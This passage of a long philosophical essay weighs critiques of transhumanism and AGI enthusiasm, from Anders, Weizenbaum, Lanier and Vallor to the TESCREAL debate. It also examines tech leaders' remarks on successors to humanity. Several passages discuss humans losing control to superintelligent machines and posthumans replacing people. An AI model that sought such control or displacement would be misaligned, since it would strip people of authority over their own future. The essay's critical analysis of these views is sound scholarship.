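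A third objection was that nobody had ever seen this shame. Anders said that shame conceals itself, sometimes behind a show of boldness, which makes his theory very hard to test. If lowered eyes are a sign of shame and a confident manner is a sign of hidden shame, nothing T. did could have counted against the diagnosis. T. never said what he felt, and in March 1942 he may have been thinking about the war.

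Anders has better evidence in how officials talked. An American air force instructor told recruits that man is a "faulty construction" for the tasks he must perform. Nobody constructed human beings, so the phrase makes sense only to someone who already thinks of them as parts for a machine. In May 1956 an American aircraft dropped a hydrogen bomb six kilometres off target because the pilot had forgotten a lever. According to Reuters, an air force official said that this is always possible when dealing with human beings. Anders thought this went beyond the old excuse that everyone makes mistakes, because it treated people first of all as a source of error.

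Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, objects that Anders blames mechanization for what capitalism does. The instructor's remark partly supports this objection, although the instructor worked for an air force and not a company. A machine has no standards for judging anyone faulty. The air force set the task and chose to measure its recruits by it, as an employer does when she compares a clerk with software.

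Anders wrote before the transhumanist movement existed, but the Hannah Arendt Center's *Martin Heidegger and Günther Anders on Technology* (2019) connects his idea with Kurzweil. The idea fits uploading well, since an upload would replace a body that was born with one that was designed. It fits More's views poorly, because he wants people to direct their own development, which sounds like the pride of the self-made man that Anders thought was disappearing.

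Anders's theory applies even more strongly to better machines, because T. was ashamed of how good the machines were. AEI's *The Phenomenology of Getting AGI-Pilled* describes people who read a machine's essay, find it as good as a thoughtful person's, and are "left speechless" because they cannot say how they differ from the machine. Their reaction strikingly resembles T.'s, although being lost for words is not the same as being ashamed.

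### Judgement as calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to a similar worry through his own program, ELIZA, which he published in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. A user who mentioned her mother was asked to say more about her family. Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew that ELIZA was a program, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Some psychiatrists expected such programs to treat patients. Weizenbaum wondered what they must think therapy was if they believed a few simple rules could do it.

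In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, a calculation that a computer can do once it has rules and a goal, from choosing, which requires judgement. He thought judgement draws on having lived a human life. John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought it obscene even to ask. He argued that computers ought not to do certain things, whether or not they could.

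This "ought" has survived fifty years of progress because it never depended on the limits of computers, but it needs a better reason than Weizenbaum's disgust. If a program gave fairer sentences than tired judges do, a defendant who got a shorter sentence would hardly feel belittled. But he would lose an exchange between persons, in which he can demand reasons from someone who lives under the same law and must answer for the decision. Buchanan made such mutual accountability part of what it is to be a person. It is less clear whether it is worth a longer sentence.

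Weizenbaum also believed that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns. This belief has held up less well, since today's language models, trained on human writing, respond to a description of grief far better than ELIZA did. They still lack the experience of losing someone, which is what mattered to Weizenbaum.

### Lowered standards

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and a pioneer of virtual reality, thinks people constantly make machines seem intelligent by lowering the standard they expect of a person. In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) he starts from Alan Turing's test of 1950, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. A machine may pass because its conversation has improved or because the judge has come to expect less of a person, and the result alone can't show which.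 As examples of lowered standards, Lanier cites bankers who trusted algorithms to calculate the risk of bad loans before the financial crash, and schools that taught to standardized tests so that an algorithm would rate their pupils highly.

The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci writes in *Engineering Prophecies* that if a machine can answer your emails for you, it may be as smart as you, or you may have come to expect very little from an email. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the opposite tendency, in which people raise the standard for machine intelligence whenever machines improve. Both observations can be accurate, since a manager may accept a lifeless memo from a chatbot and still insist that chatbots aren't really intelligent.

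Mathematics is a cleaner test, because a conjecture doesn't get easier when people expect less. The Riemann hypothesis was as hard in 2026 as in 1859. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) recounts another result from that autumn, in which some ten thousand software agents run by OpenAI took 88 hours to prove that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The proof filled 166 pages, and 616,000 lines of Lean certified it. Lowered standards cannot account for that, so Lanier's claim has failed as a general explanation of why machines look clever. It remains a fair warning about essays, emails and conversation, where the reader is the only checker.

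Gamburd is a mathematician, but his worry is close to Lanier's. A published proof used to show both that a theorem was true and that somebody understood why. When he wrote, shortly after the announcement, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the OpenAI proof in full. He contrasts it with earlier work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who also used machine assistance. Buckmaster explained the main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in half an hour on the telephone. A certificate shows only that a proof is correct, and Gamburd quotes Henri Poincaré's remark that to understand a theory it is not enough to know that the route is free of obstacles.

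Gamburd expects that machines will soon produce proofs too tangled for anyone to follow in a lifetime, because their training rewards correct proofs whether or not they are readable. If mathematicians came to treat a certificate of correctness as all they had ever wanted from a proof, they would have lowered their standards. But that would be their own doing, since they can go on asking for explanations. Anyone with the patience can presumably still read the 166 pages.

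### The word "superhuman"

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, objects to calling AI "superhuman". Her 2024 essay *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* describes an exchange at a conference the previous September with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who warns that people may lose control to superhuman AI. She asked him how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Bengio replied, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" Vallor doubts that it is, but she doesn't find the idea absurd. She was shocked that he would not at first grant that human intelligence, whatever it runs on, involves more than completing tasks.

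She argues that a superhuman being has human powers to a higher degree, and perhaps some further powers. Superman, for example, loves, grieves and doubts more intensely than we do. Rockets also fly and forklifts also lift heavy things, but nobody calls them superhuman. AI systems feel nothing and are, in her phrase, "dark inside", so anyone who calls them superhuman implies that feeling and caring were never an important part of being human. She thinks OpenAI's charter encourages this view by defining artificial general intelligence as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which excludes activities with no market price, such as playing with your child.

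People use "superhuman" more loosely than Vallor allows. When they speak of superhuman strength or patience, they are comparing a single quality without ranking persons. In an article discussed in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, four scholars argue that today's AI already has general intelligence, and they remark in passing that a pocket calculator lacks it despite its "superhuman ability at calculations". They are clearly not ranking calculators above people. A radiologist can likewise admit that a program spots tumours better than her colleague does without thinking any less of the colleague.

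Vallor would reply that people don't keep the two apart. She writes that when someone points out in a lecture or an online forum that ChatGPT only generates expected patterns of language, somebody is likely to answer in complete seriousness, "But so are we." This is an anecdote, but many readers will have heard the same thing. Leo XIV also had this way of thinking in mind when he warned against making intelligence the measure of everything.

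She has since criticized the idea of general intelligence itself. In October 2025 she compared it to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. If no such quantity exists, machines cannot have more of it than we do, and there is no basis for ranking minds overall. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), a blog post that quotes her, finds much of this persuasive but argues that she has missed the term's economic meaning. This defense of the term concedes her complaint, since an economic term measures what employers will pay for, not general intelligence.

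Part of Vallor's essay assumed that machines would stay incapable. She called systems like ChatGPT "mindless mechanical remixers and regurgitators of culture", but a machine could not regurgitate a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had written one. Gamburd recalls that when the number theorist Peter Sarnak played down the machines' successes in mathematical olympiads, Sarnak's former student Jacob Tsimerman asked him, "When would you change your mind?" Vallor could fairly be asked the same question. In an interview, *What’s driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), she said she has no principled reason to think a machine mind is impossible, but that Claude is not one and only plays the part.

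So she now relies on the difference between having a mind and lacking one, which no theorem can settle. That protects her argument from the results of 2026, but it is a risky basis for self-respect. People who valued themselves for being the only ones who feel would lose that reason if a machine became conscious.

### Technology as salvation

Anders noticed that religions have repeatedly treated having been born as a stain, and that legends freed some of their founders from it. The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that the ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Eriugena held that the practical arts could help restore the likeness to God that Adam had lost in the Fall. Noble traced this hope through medieval monks and Francis Bacon to the engineers of spaceflight, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence. He thought it made them care too little about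 what ordinary people need on earth.

Geraci gave the idea its most exact form in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He found that popular robotics books repeat the main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which God is about to end the present world and replace it with a better one. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) sets out the parallels in more detail.

| Element | Apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil |
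|---|---|---|
| Corrupt world | Evil makes good people suffer | The mind is stuck in a body that learns slowly, forgets and dies |
| Coming break | God will soon defeat evil, as he has planned | Evolution leads inevitably, and soon, to the singularity |
| Purified bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Uploaded minds in robots, and later in virtual bodies |
| New kingdom | A realm free of evil, for ever | Cyberspace, and a universe turned into thinking matter |

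One sentence from Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* fits this religious pattern well. He predicts that the "'dumb' matter and mechanisms of the universe" will turn into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". Calling matter "dumb" implies that the present world is deficient. He attaches no conditions to the prediction because he thinks a law of accelerating returns guarantees it, much as a divine plan would. The sublime intelligence that fills the universe corresponds to the new kingdom. Only the purified body is missing, and Kurzweil had supplied that in an earlier book, writing that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine".

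Kurzweil's vision matches the Book of Revelation only loosely. In Revelation, God judges the wicked, whereas Kurzweil's matter is stupid but has done nothing wrong, and nobody judges it. Geraci notes that Warwick also departs from the pattern of escape from the body, because he expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Geraci also points to Japan, where Shinto priests performed rites when factories installed their early robots. People whose tradition can find the sacred in made objects have less reason to link robots with escape from the body, so the technology alone does not seem to explain the Western story.

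The religious reading supports the charge of belittlement because, if the body is part of a fallen world, people who are content to live and die in a body look pitiable. Geraci thinks Moravec and Kurzweil value the mind and treat the body as a hindrance to it. Ross (2019) similarly argues in *Transhumanism* that transhumanists believe everything about human beings can be conceived as a technical problem.

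Wishing to cure death doesn't imply contempt for the living, any more than treating cancer implies contempt for patients. Ross himself quotes Bostrom's description of transhumanism as an outgrowth of secular humanism and the Enlightenment. When Moravec writes that the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" is the worst aspect of personal death, he is angry because he thinks a mind is worth keeping. His wording is still odd, since a widow would hardly say she misses her husband's knowledge and function. The critics are right that descriptions like this one leave out most of what makes a death terrible, but it doesn't follow that the wish behind them is contemptuous.

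Some writers dismiss the forecasts for following a religious pattern. Gómez-Marín, in *The false religion of transhumanism*, calls the movement a death cult. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds six stages in both scripture and warnings about AI: a soiled world, prophecy, tribulation, mortal danger, rescue and utopia. He infers from the similarity that the warnings matter more as expressions of ancient anxiety than for policy.

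That inference fails, because a river authority's flood warning also has a prophecy, a time of trial and a rescue, and people should still move to higher ground. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 failed or pending dates for the end of the world. The list is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers only a date, but it has little bearing on a forecast that comes with evidence. Geraci is more careful and sets aside whether the predictions are accurate. He wants the public to see the religious promises in these books because the books influence which research gets funded. A reader can accept that and also conclude that people who long for a forecast to come true should ask for more evidence than they otherwise would.

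The comparison with scripture never depended on machines being incapable, though it was easier to take lightly when they were. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci thought the leap from better email to godlike machines was greater than its champions admitted. The proofs of 2026 have shortened that leap for intellect, but they don't support the idea that anyone will upload a mind or bring back the dead, which the promise of eternal life depends on. Geraci's reading therefore now fits Kurzweil's hopes for people much better than his predictions about machines.

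## The argument that these visions serve an elite and revive eugenics

Anders, Lanier and Vallor criticize the way enthusiasts describe human beings. Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, instead ask who the enthusiasts are, where their ideas came from and who funds them. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they group seven outlooks under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want intelligent life to spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists, in this sense, belong to a community that Yudkowsky founded to improve how people reason. Effective altruists use evidence to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists think our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. In *The Media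 Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres recalls being an active member of this movement from 2009 to 2019.

Gebru and Torres claim that these outlooks descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement, that the same people and institutions sustain them, and that the outlooks drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could take on almost any intellectual task. Each claim could be true without the others. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the old eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and the resulting systems "harm marginalized groups and centralize power".

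### Descent from eugenics

Eugenicists in the tradition of Francis Galton tried to improve the "human stock" by encouraging supposedly fit people to have children and preventing others from having any. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) explains that Gebru and Torres distinguish this first wave from a second, which emerged in the 1990s after genetic engineering had made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. They treat transhumanism as part of the second wave but say first-wave eugenicists invented it. In a public conversation between the two, transcribed by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says some eugenicists who hoped to breed the best possible humans went on to ask why they should stop there. Gebru had expected only an indirect link between eugenics and AGI. She changed her mind after reading Ben Goertzel,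 whom Torres credits with naming AGI in 2007, because he was also a cosmist who hoped to create posthumans that were not human at all.

The history is partly right. According to Globaia's digest of the paper, Julian Huxley was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, so he had clearly not given up eugenics when he proposed the word "transhumanism" in 1957. But by More's account the modern movement did not get the word from him, which makes the link between them rather weak. The link to effective altruism is weaker still. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post by a supporter, traces that movement to the philosophers William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Peter Singer, and denies that any of them is a eugenicist. Torres would dispute this in Singer's case, because Singer co-wrote a book in the 1980s that defended ending the lives of some disabled newborns.

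Even if these ideas descended directly from eugenics, that would not show they are false. Galton also developed correlation and regression, which Gebru's field uses every day, and nobody thinks his support for eugenics makes a regression's results wrong. *Against TESCREALISM* compares the argument to calling a man a eugenicist because his great-great-grandfather was one. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces the critics' own language about millenarian hopes to theological disputes of the early and mid twentieth century, so if ancestry could refute a view, it would refute the critics' view as well.

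Critics can still use transhumanism's roots in eugenics to decide where to look for inherited faults. Eugenics was wrong chiefly because officials sterilized people against their will and because its supporters thought some people's lives were worth less than others'. Transhumanists reject the coercion, and More's principles rule it out. Torres replies that even a "liberal" eugenics, in which parents choose, would restrict freedom in practice. One can assess this prediction about social pressure without reference to Huxley.

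The evidence about ranking people is more troubling. Gebru and Torres point to a preoccupation with IQ and to leading longtermists who have approvingly cited Charles Murray, whom Gebru and Torres regard as a scientific racist. Torres (2026) says in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that Yudkowsky has likened keeping biological humans in a posthuman world to deliberately having a disabled child. If he did, this is stronger evidence than anything Huxley wrote, because Yudkowsky is alive and influential and is talking about the future he hopes for. But it need not mean that he thinks disabled people have a lower moral status. A mother can hope that her baby will hear without believing that deaf people matter less. We would need the rest of what Yudkowsky said to tell whether he was comparing welfare or worth, and the charge of eugenics should rest on evidence of that kind.

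### Shared people and institutions

Gebru and Torres first used the acronym to avoid repeating long explanations. They could hardly mention Bostrom without explaining that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity, was close to Goertzel and had helped to found longtermism. His institute at Oxford also shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. They had to give similar explanations when they mentioned other people.

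Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees that these circles share assumptions that outsiders may miss. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it are to blame for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that intelligences descended from us should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections, free criticism of rulers and equal laws, and would need a name for these shared beliefs.

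Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the seven outlooks as if they accepted the rest. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven. *Against TESCREALISM* reports that its own writer did not know what roughly half of them were. It also mentions Brian Tomasik, a writer concerned with preventing extreme suffering, who belongs to these circles but strongly opposes both digital minds and space colonization. In Truthdig's transcript, Gebru partly concedes the point, saying that the "REAL" part of the acronym does not have to be transhumanist.

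James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, go further in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, accusing Gebru and Torres of using a "conspiracy framework" that joins universities, companies and charities into one network and then connects it with racism and right-wing politics. They say that the TESCREAL bundle merges rival philosophies and that the critics ignore the progressive wing of each. Hughes is a left-wing transhumanist, so he has a personal stake in this, but he has also called billionaires the hostile posthumans of today. He and Sennesh share some of the criticisms of the elites, but they fear that wholesale condemnation will discourage the left from thinking about new technology at all. They were still making this case two years later in the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

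Gebru and Torres cite grants, job titles and office leases that anyone can look up, so "conspiracy" is the wrong word for their argument, since a conspiracy theory needs a secret plan. The objection that they merge rival groups is much stronger. Ideas and money do move easily between the groups, as their shared institutions show, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky fit nearly every label. But sharing an institution is not evidence of what a particular member believes, and quoting an Extropian does not help a critic refute longtermism.

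### Paradise and the people alive now

Torres also thinks the bundle is dangerous, because people who expect to create paradise may sacrifice the living for it. Some longtermist arguments are alarming. Bostrom, for example, argues that a very small reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh the certain deaths of many people alive today. Brennan replies that moral philosophers of every school argue about repugnant cases and mostly ignore their own conclusions in their daily lives. Rationalists and effective altruists are unusual because they act on some of theirs, and Brennan admits that this is the source of the danger. Yet the activities Torres documents are mostly raising money, advising governments and coaching one another on how to talk to journalists. Their larger funders also give to help both people alive now and people yet to be born.

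Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might kill us all within thirty years will worry more about AI than about the climate, and philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". But Brennan's own discussion of climate change shows that philosophy does matter. Brennan cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-a-thousand chance that climate change will cause human extinction. That risk is equivalent to about 8 million deaths if we count only the 8.3 billion people now alive, and to the loss of another billion lives if we also count a trillion possible descendants. Brennan even remarks that longtermists should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes for this reason.

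Brennan's criticism of Torres's own proposals is stronger. Torres has called for people to slow or stop technological innovation, and for an end to economic growth and to attempts to "subjugate and control" nature. Brennan points out that through most of history only half of all children reached fifteen, whereas 96 per cent do now. People on ventilators and premature babies in incubators survive because people control nature. This objection is difficult for a critic of eugenics, since disabled people would be among the first to die without that control. Brennan allows that Torres may have overstated the view. Torres could also still be right about the dangers of the bundle, even with a poor alternative.

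### Who would gain

Alexander Thomas, a media scholar at the University of East London, argues in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (2024) that transhumanists pay too little attention to capitalism. Where More imagines individuals choosing improvements for themselves, Thomas thinks competition would largely determine which improvements people adopt, favouring those that make them more productive. Suppose a drug lets clerks work a fifth faster. The first clerk to take it may win a promotion. Once all of them take it, none has an advantage, anyone who stops falls behind, and the employer gets a fifth more work for the same wages. Fukuyama had asked whether people would have any real choice but to follow the enhanced, and a labour market could remove that choice in this way. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* similarly connects transhumanist politics with "patriarchal billionaire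 capitalism" and with authoritarian movements.

The argument is strongest for enhancements that are valuable only in competition. Glasses make clerks more productive, which no doubt benefits their employers, but they also let clerks see their children's faces, a benefit employers cannot take away. A longer healthy life would likewise benefit the person living it. The danger with such enhancements is that only the rich could afford them, a problem governments have dealt with before, though not always well.

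Other critics think an elite benefits from the story itself, before anyone has built or enhanced anything. In a December 2025 essay, James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, treats superintelligence as a political story. He argues that people who believe such a machine is inevitable have less reason to ask who owns today's systems and tend to defer to those who claim to understand what is coming. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Andreessen, an investor in AI companies, who wrote in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventable deaths of this kind are a form of murder. His argument implies that regulators who slow those companies down are guilty of it.

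The fear of extinction can also look self-serving. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which tries to describe the rival camps fairly, reports the charge that wealthy people dwell on extinction because it is almost the only harm from AI that would affect them. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter to argue that the "humanity" these utopias promise to liberate excludes Black and marginalized people.

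A belief can be true even if it is convenient for those who hold it or has roots in eugenics. If AI would cure diseases sooner, delaying it would lead to more deaths, whatever Andreessen owns. Extinction would kill the poor as well as the rich, so preventing it would hardly benefit only an elite. The critics have a stronger argument about who gets to decide. Torres quotes Sam Altman on how he would feel as an outsider to his own project: "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" Altman said this in 2016 while describing a plan, never carried out, to let people around the world elect representatives to a governing board. His question still applies, whether or not he is a transhumanist.

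### From creating posthumans to replacing people

Torres has more recently accused much of Silicon Valley of favouring human extinction. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres describes a two-step agenda of creating or becoming a new posthuman species and then letting that species replace humanity. People who accept both steps hold the "replacement view", while those who want posthumans to live alongside ordinary people hold the "coexistence view".

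Torres complains that journalists notice only successionists, including those in the small "Worthy Successor" movement, who would hand the world to machines unrelated to us. Many others in Silicon Valley dislike that idea because they want to become posthuman themselves. They hope a superintelligence will help them upload their minds and live among the stars. According to Torres, the two camps disagree only about which kind of posthuman should replace us.

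Torres thinks this criticism also applies to the coexistence view, because coexistence would be unstable. In a world run by posthumans, ordinary people would have nothing to contribute to science, technology, the economy or politics, but would still consume resources that far larger minds could put to other uses. Torres sees no reason why posthumans would keep them. Some posthumans might even think it kinder to let humanity end. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as asking whether we are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around.

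This forecast deserves to be taken seriously, though people do not always get rid of those who are useless to them. We support pensioners and set aside land for animals that earn us nothing. A civilization of the size these visionaries imagine would also lose little by sharing. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so posthumans could leave us that light and collect the rest. But if they did not care about us at all, they would not accept even that small loss, so the coexistence view depends on what posthumans would value. Even good will might not be enough. In Shulman and Bostrom's world of digital minds that copy themselves, people can lose nearly everything under a rule that gives every being an equal share. This gives Torres a better argument than human uselessness does, because it doesn't require ill will.

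The step from forecasting extinction to accusing people of favouring it is weaker. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) classifies people by how they judge extinction. Some think it bad only because of how it would happen, some think it involves a further loss, and "pro-extinctionists" think it would in some sense be better. By that standard, someone who wants humans and posthumans to share the world may be reckless if the plan would end in extinction, but is not a pro-extinctionist. The label fits Yudkowsky especially poorly, since he campaigns to stop AI research that he expects to kill everyone. Torres can answer that Yudkowsky objects only to the wrong successors and would welcome the right ones. That may be so, but whether he wants the machines built now makes a great practical difference to everyone alive today.

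How *Homo sapiens* disappeared would also matter. If every person freely chose to become posthuman, the species would be extinct without anyone having died, much as a language can disappear when its speakers' children prefer another. One might still regret the loss, but the serious wrong would be to people who declined to change, and Torres's argument is strongest when applied to them.

### What Thiel, Musk, Altman and Amodei have said

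Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, cites as evidence a famous interview with Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal. In June 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel began with "Uh", then said that he didn't know and that the question had many others implicit in it. Douthat then asked directly whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said, "Yes."

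Torres also reports that Thiel went on to say that technology should let people transform their hearts, minds and entire bodies. This suggests a less sinister reading of his hesitation over whether the human race should endure. If he hopes that humans will become something very different, he may have to decide whether the result would still be the human race before he can answer. When uploading came up, Thiel said, "I'd rather have my body," and Torres accepts that he does not seem to want autonomous machines to replace us. His hesitation is still startling, since most people would have said yes at once, but it is poor evidence that he wants humans to go extinct.

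Elon Musk's remarks are harder to interpret because they have changed. In August 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Musk wrote that he hoped we were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and loads the main system. On 5 October 2026 he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", which made the role he had feared in 2014 sound like an achievement. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) made this reversal its headline, but added that he still warned about the risks of AI.

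Several readers who don't much like one another drew the same conclusion. In posts that Torres reproduces, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that Musk "is ready to replace humans with machines", the psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally revealed his real views, and Dean Ball of OpenAI took him to mean that humanity is building a successor species.

Some of Musk's other statements fit this reading badly. At an event in 2024, he predicted that nearly all intelligence would be digital but that biological intelligence could serve "as a backstop", Nordot reported. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Wants to Turn AI Into a Cosmic Religion* quotes his belief that an AI that thinks far enough ahead "will care about increasing the birth rate and extending humanity to the stars". Two months after the bootloader post, he refused to reduce humanity to a bootloader on a podcast from the magazine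 *Tablet*, according to the Chinese report *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (凤凰网, 2026). He argued that civilization should keep humans as a safety net because they have already shown that they can survive on Earth, while the reliability of digital superintelligence has not yet been established.

The metaphor can be read this way, since a computer keeps its bootloader and needs it at every restart. But a backup has low status. On the same podcast, Musk compared humans beside superintelligence to a tribe of chimpanzees. In an October interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, which 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) translated into Chinese, he said that humans could not expect to stay in control of machines so much cleverer than themselves. He said the machines would probably watch us from a distance, as we watch chimpanzees in a reserve. Musk therefore seems to expect that people will survive but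 lose their rank and authority. Most critics object to that outcome too, though it differs from the replacement view.

Altman, who heads OpenAI, had used the same metaphor in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He guessed that humans would either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or find a way to merge with it, which he preferred. Torres adds that Altman signed up with Nectome, a start-up that offered to preserve customers' brains in the hope that someone could later upload them. This is good evidence that Altman takes uploading seriously for himself, but it shows little about what he wants for other people. In the post, he presented merging as a way for humans to avoid replacement.

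Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) is the weakest of Torres's examples. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that rapid medical progress might bring the ability "to increase human intelligence or radically modify human biology", and that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Both remarks come from a part of the essay about what could go wrong as an indirect result of AI's successes. Amodei worries there that people who make themselves more intelligent might also become unstable or hungry for power, and he calls the risks of uploading disquieting. Torres nevertheless reads the remarks as a statement of the ultimate goal, with risks that engineers will have to overcome on the way. Amodei has some sympathy with transhumanism, since he hopes such changes will turn out well if people make them responsibly. But nothing in the passage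 implies that ordinary people should die out. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say so in public, and although a critic may suspect that he secretly thinks it, his silence is not evidence that he does.

### Whether these beliefs guide the companies

A belief that an executive states on a podcast may have no effect on what the company does. To show influence, a critic needs to identify decisions that the belief explains better than the ordinary desire for money, power or fame does.

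The early history of AGI makes it plausible that singularitarian ideas helped to start the race to build it. In Truthdig's transcript, Gebru recalls that more than ten years earlier, people who thought AI might save or destroy humanity were on the fringe of the field, and researchers laughed at Musk's warnings. AGI had no customers then, so whoever paid for the work needed another reason. She says that effective altruists later put hundreds of millions of dollars into Anthropic. Jaiswal reports the paper's larger figure for the bundle as a whole, tens of billions from present and former billionaires. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, which would be an odd choice for founders who cared only about profit.

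These visions explain less about why the race continues. Companies can now earn a great deal from capable AI, so even an executive who had never heard of cosmism would have good reason to build the next model. Torres makes the claim harder to test by redefining TESCREAL. In a post of October 2026, Torres describes it as "just a name for the dominant, orthodox Silicon Valley worldview". By that definition, TESCREAL must dominate Silicon Valley, and we learn nothing about whether eugenics or longtermism motivates anyone there. The word has also become a label people give themselves. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, notes that Andreessen's Twitter profile for a while described him as a "TESCREAList", which sounds more like a joke at the critics' expense than a confession.

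The same ideas also lead people to opposite conclusions. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) observes that longtermists may criticize the race to build AGI because of the risk to humanity, or join it because they think our long-term future requires it. Torres answers that the two camps want the same future and disagree only about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Torres may be right, but whether a company builds AGI depends on which side of that disagreement it takes.

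*Whose Safety?* suggests how fear of an apocalypse could speed up AI development, since people who expect one may try to develop the technology first. Musk's account of his own conduct fits this well. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reported that when Musk founded xAI in 2023, he said a smarter AI would be less likely to wipe out humanity. In October 2026 he told Isaacson that no individual could halt the global competition, so he could either watch or take part, and that by taking part he might steer the result. This reasoning also serves his interest in owning an AI company. But if we take him at his word, he acted because he was convinced that someone would build superintelligence anyway. A person can believe that without accepting any of the seven outlooks, and Vinge gave the same reason in 1993 for thinking the singularity unavoidable.

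Gebru and Torres also argue that this influence shapes the products. In their view, companies build systems with no defined purpose because they want a "machine-god", and nobody can properly test a system without knowing what people should use it for. The maker of a tumour detector can measure how many tumours it misses, but a chatbot's maker cannot list everything users will ask. This difficulty affects safety whatever the makers believe. But companies also have a commercial reason to build general systems, because they can sell one model to hospitals, banks and schools instead of making a separate product for each. Gebru and Torres recommend "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. These would be easier to test, but people would need many separate tools for jobs that one chatbot now does.

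## The defence that humans would become the superior beings themselves

Nearly all the critics discussed so far assume that the superior minds will belong to somebody else. Transhumanists answer that those minds could be ours. If people enhanced themselves or merged with the machines, they would keep pace with them and have no superiors to fear. Altman preferred a merger for this reason. Bostrom's argument that posthumans could have dignity without taking any from us removes one objection to the plan, but it doesn't show that the change would be good or that the person who went through it would still exist afterwards.

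### The cost of staying as we are

Transhumanists begin with what human life is like now. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil describes our "version 1.0" bodies as frail and prone to countless kinds of failure, and complains that our thinking is extremely slow. In *One Half of an Argument* (2001), he responded to Lanier's complaint that software had got worse by comparing him to those who idealize life hundreds of years ago, when people lived less than half as long and spent many hours preparing the evening meal.

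According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. If technology could prevent most of these deaths, a decision not to develop it would have victims, although nobody could identify them in advance. *Killed by Bad Philosophy* imagines our grandchildren asking in disbelief why we rejected brain preservation and uploading when we could already store the wiring of a brain. Their reproach would be fair only if uploading would have saved us, and some transhumanists doubt that it would.

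Like Kurzweil's appeal to cancer patients, the argument from victims is strongest as a defence of medicine, and it does not yet justify making anyone cleverer than Einstein.

### The reversal test

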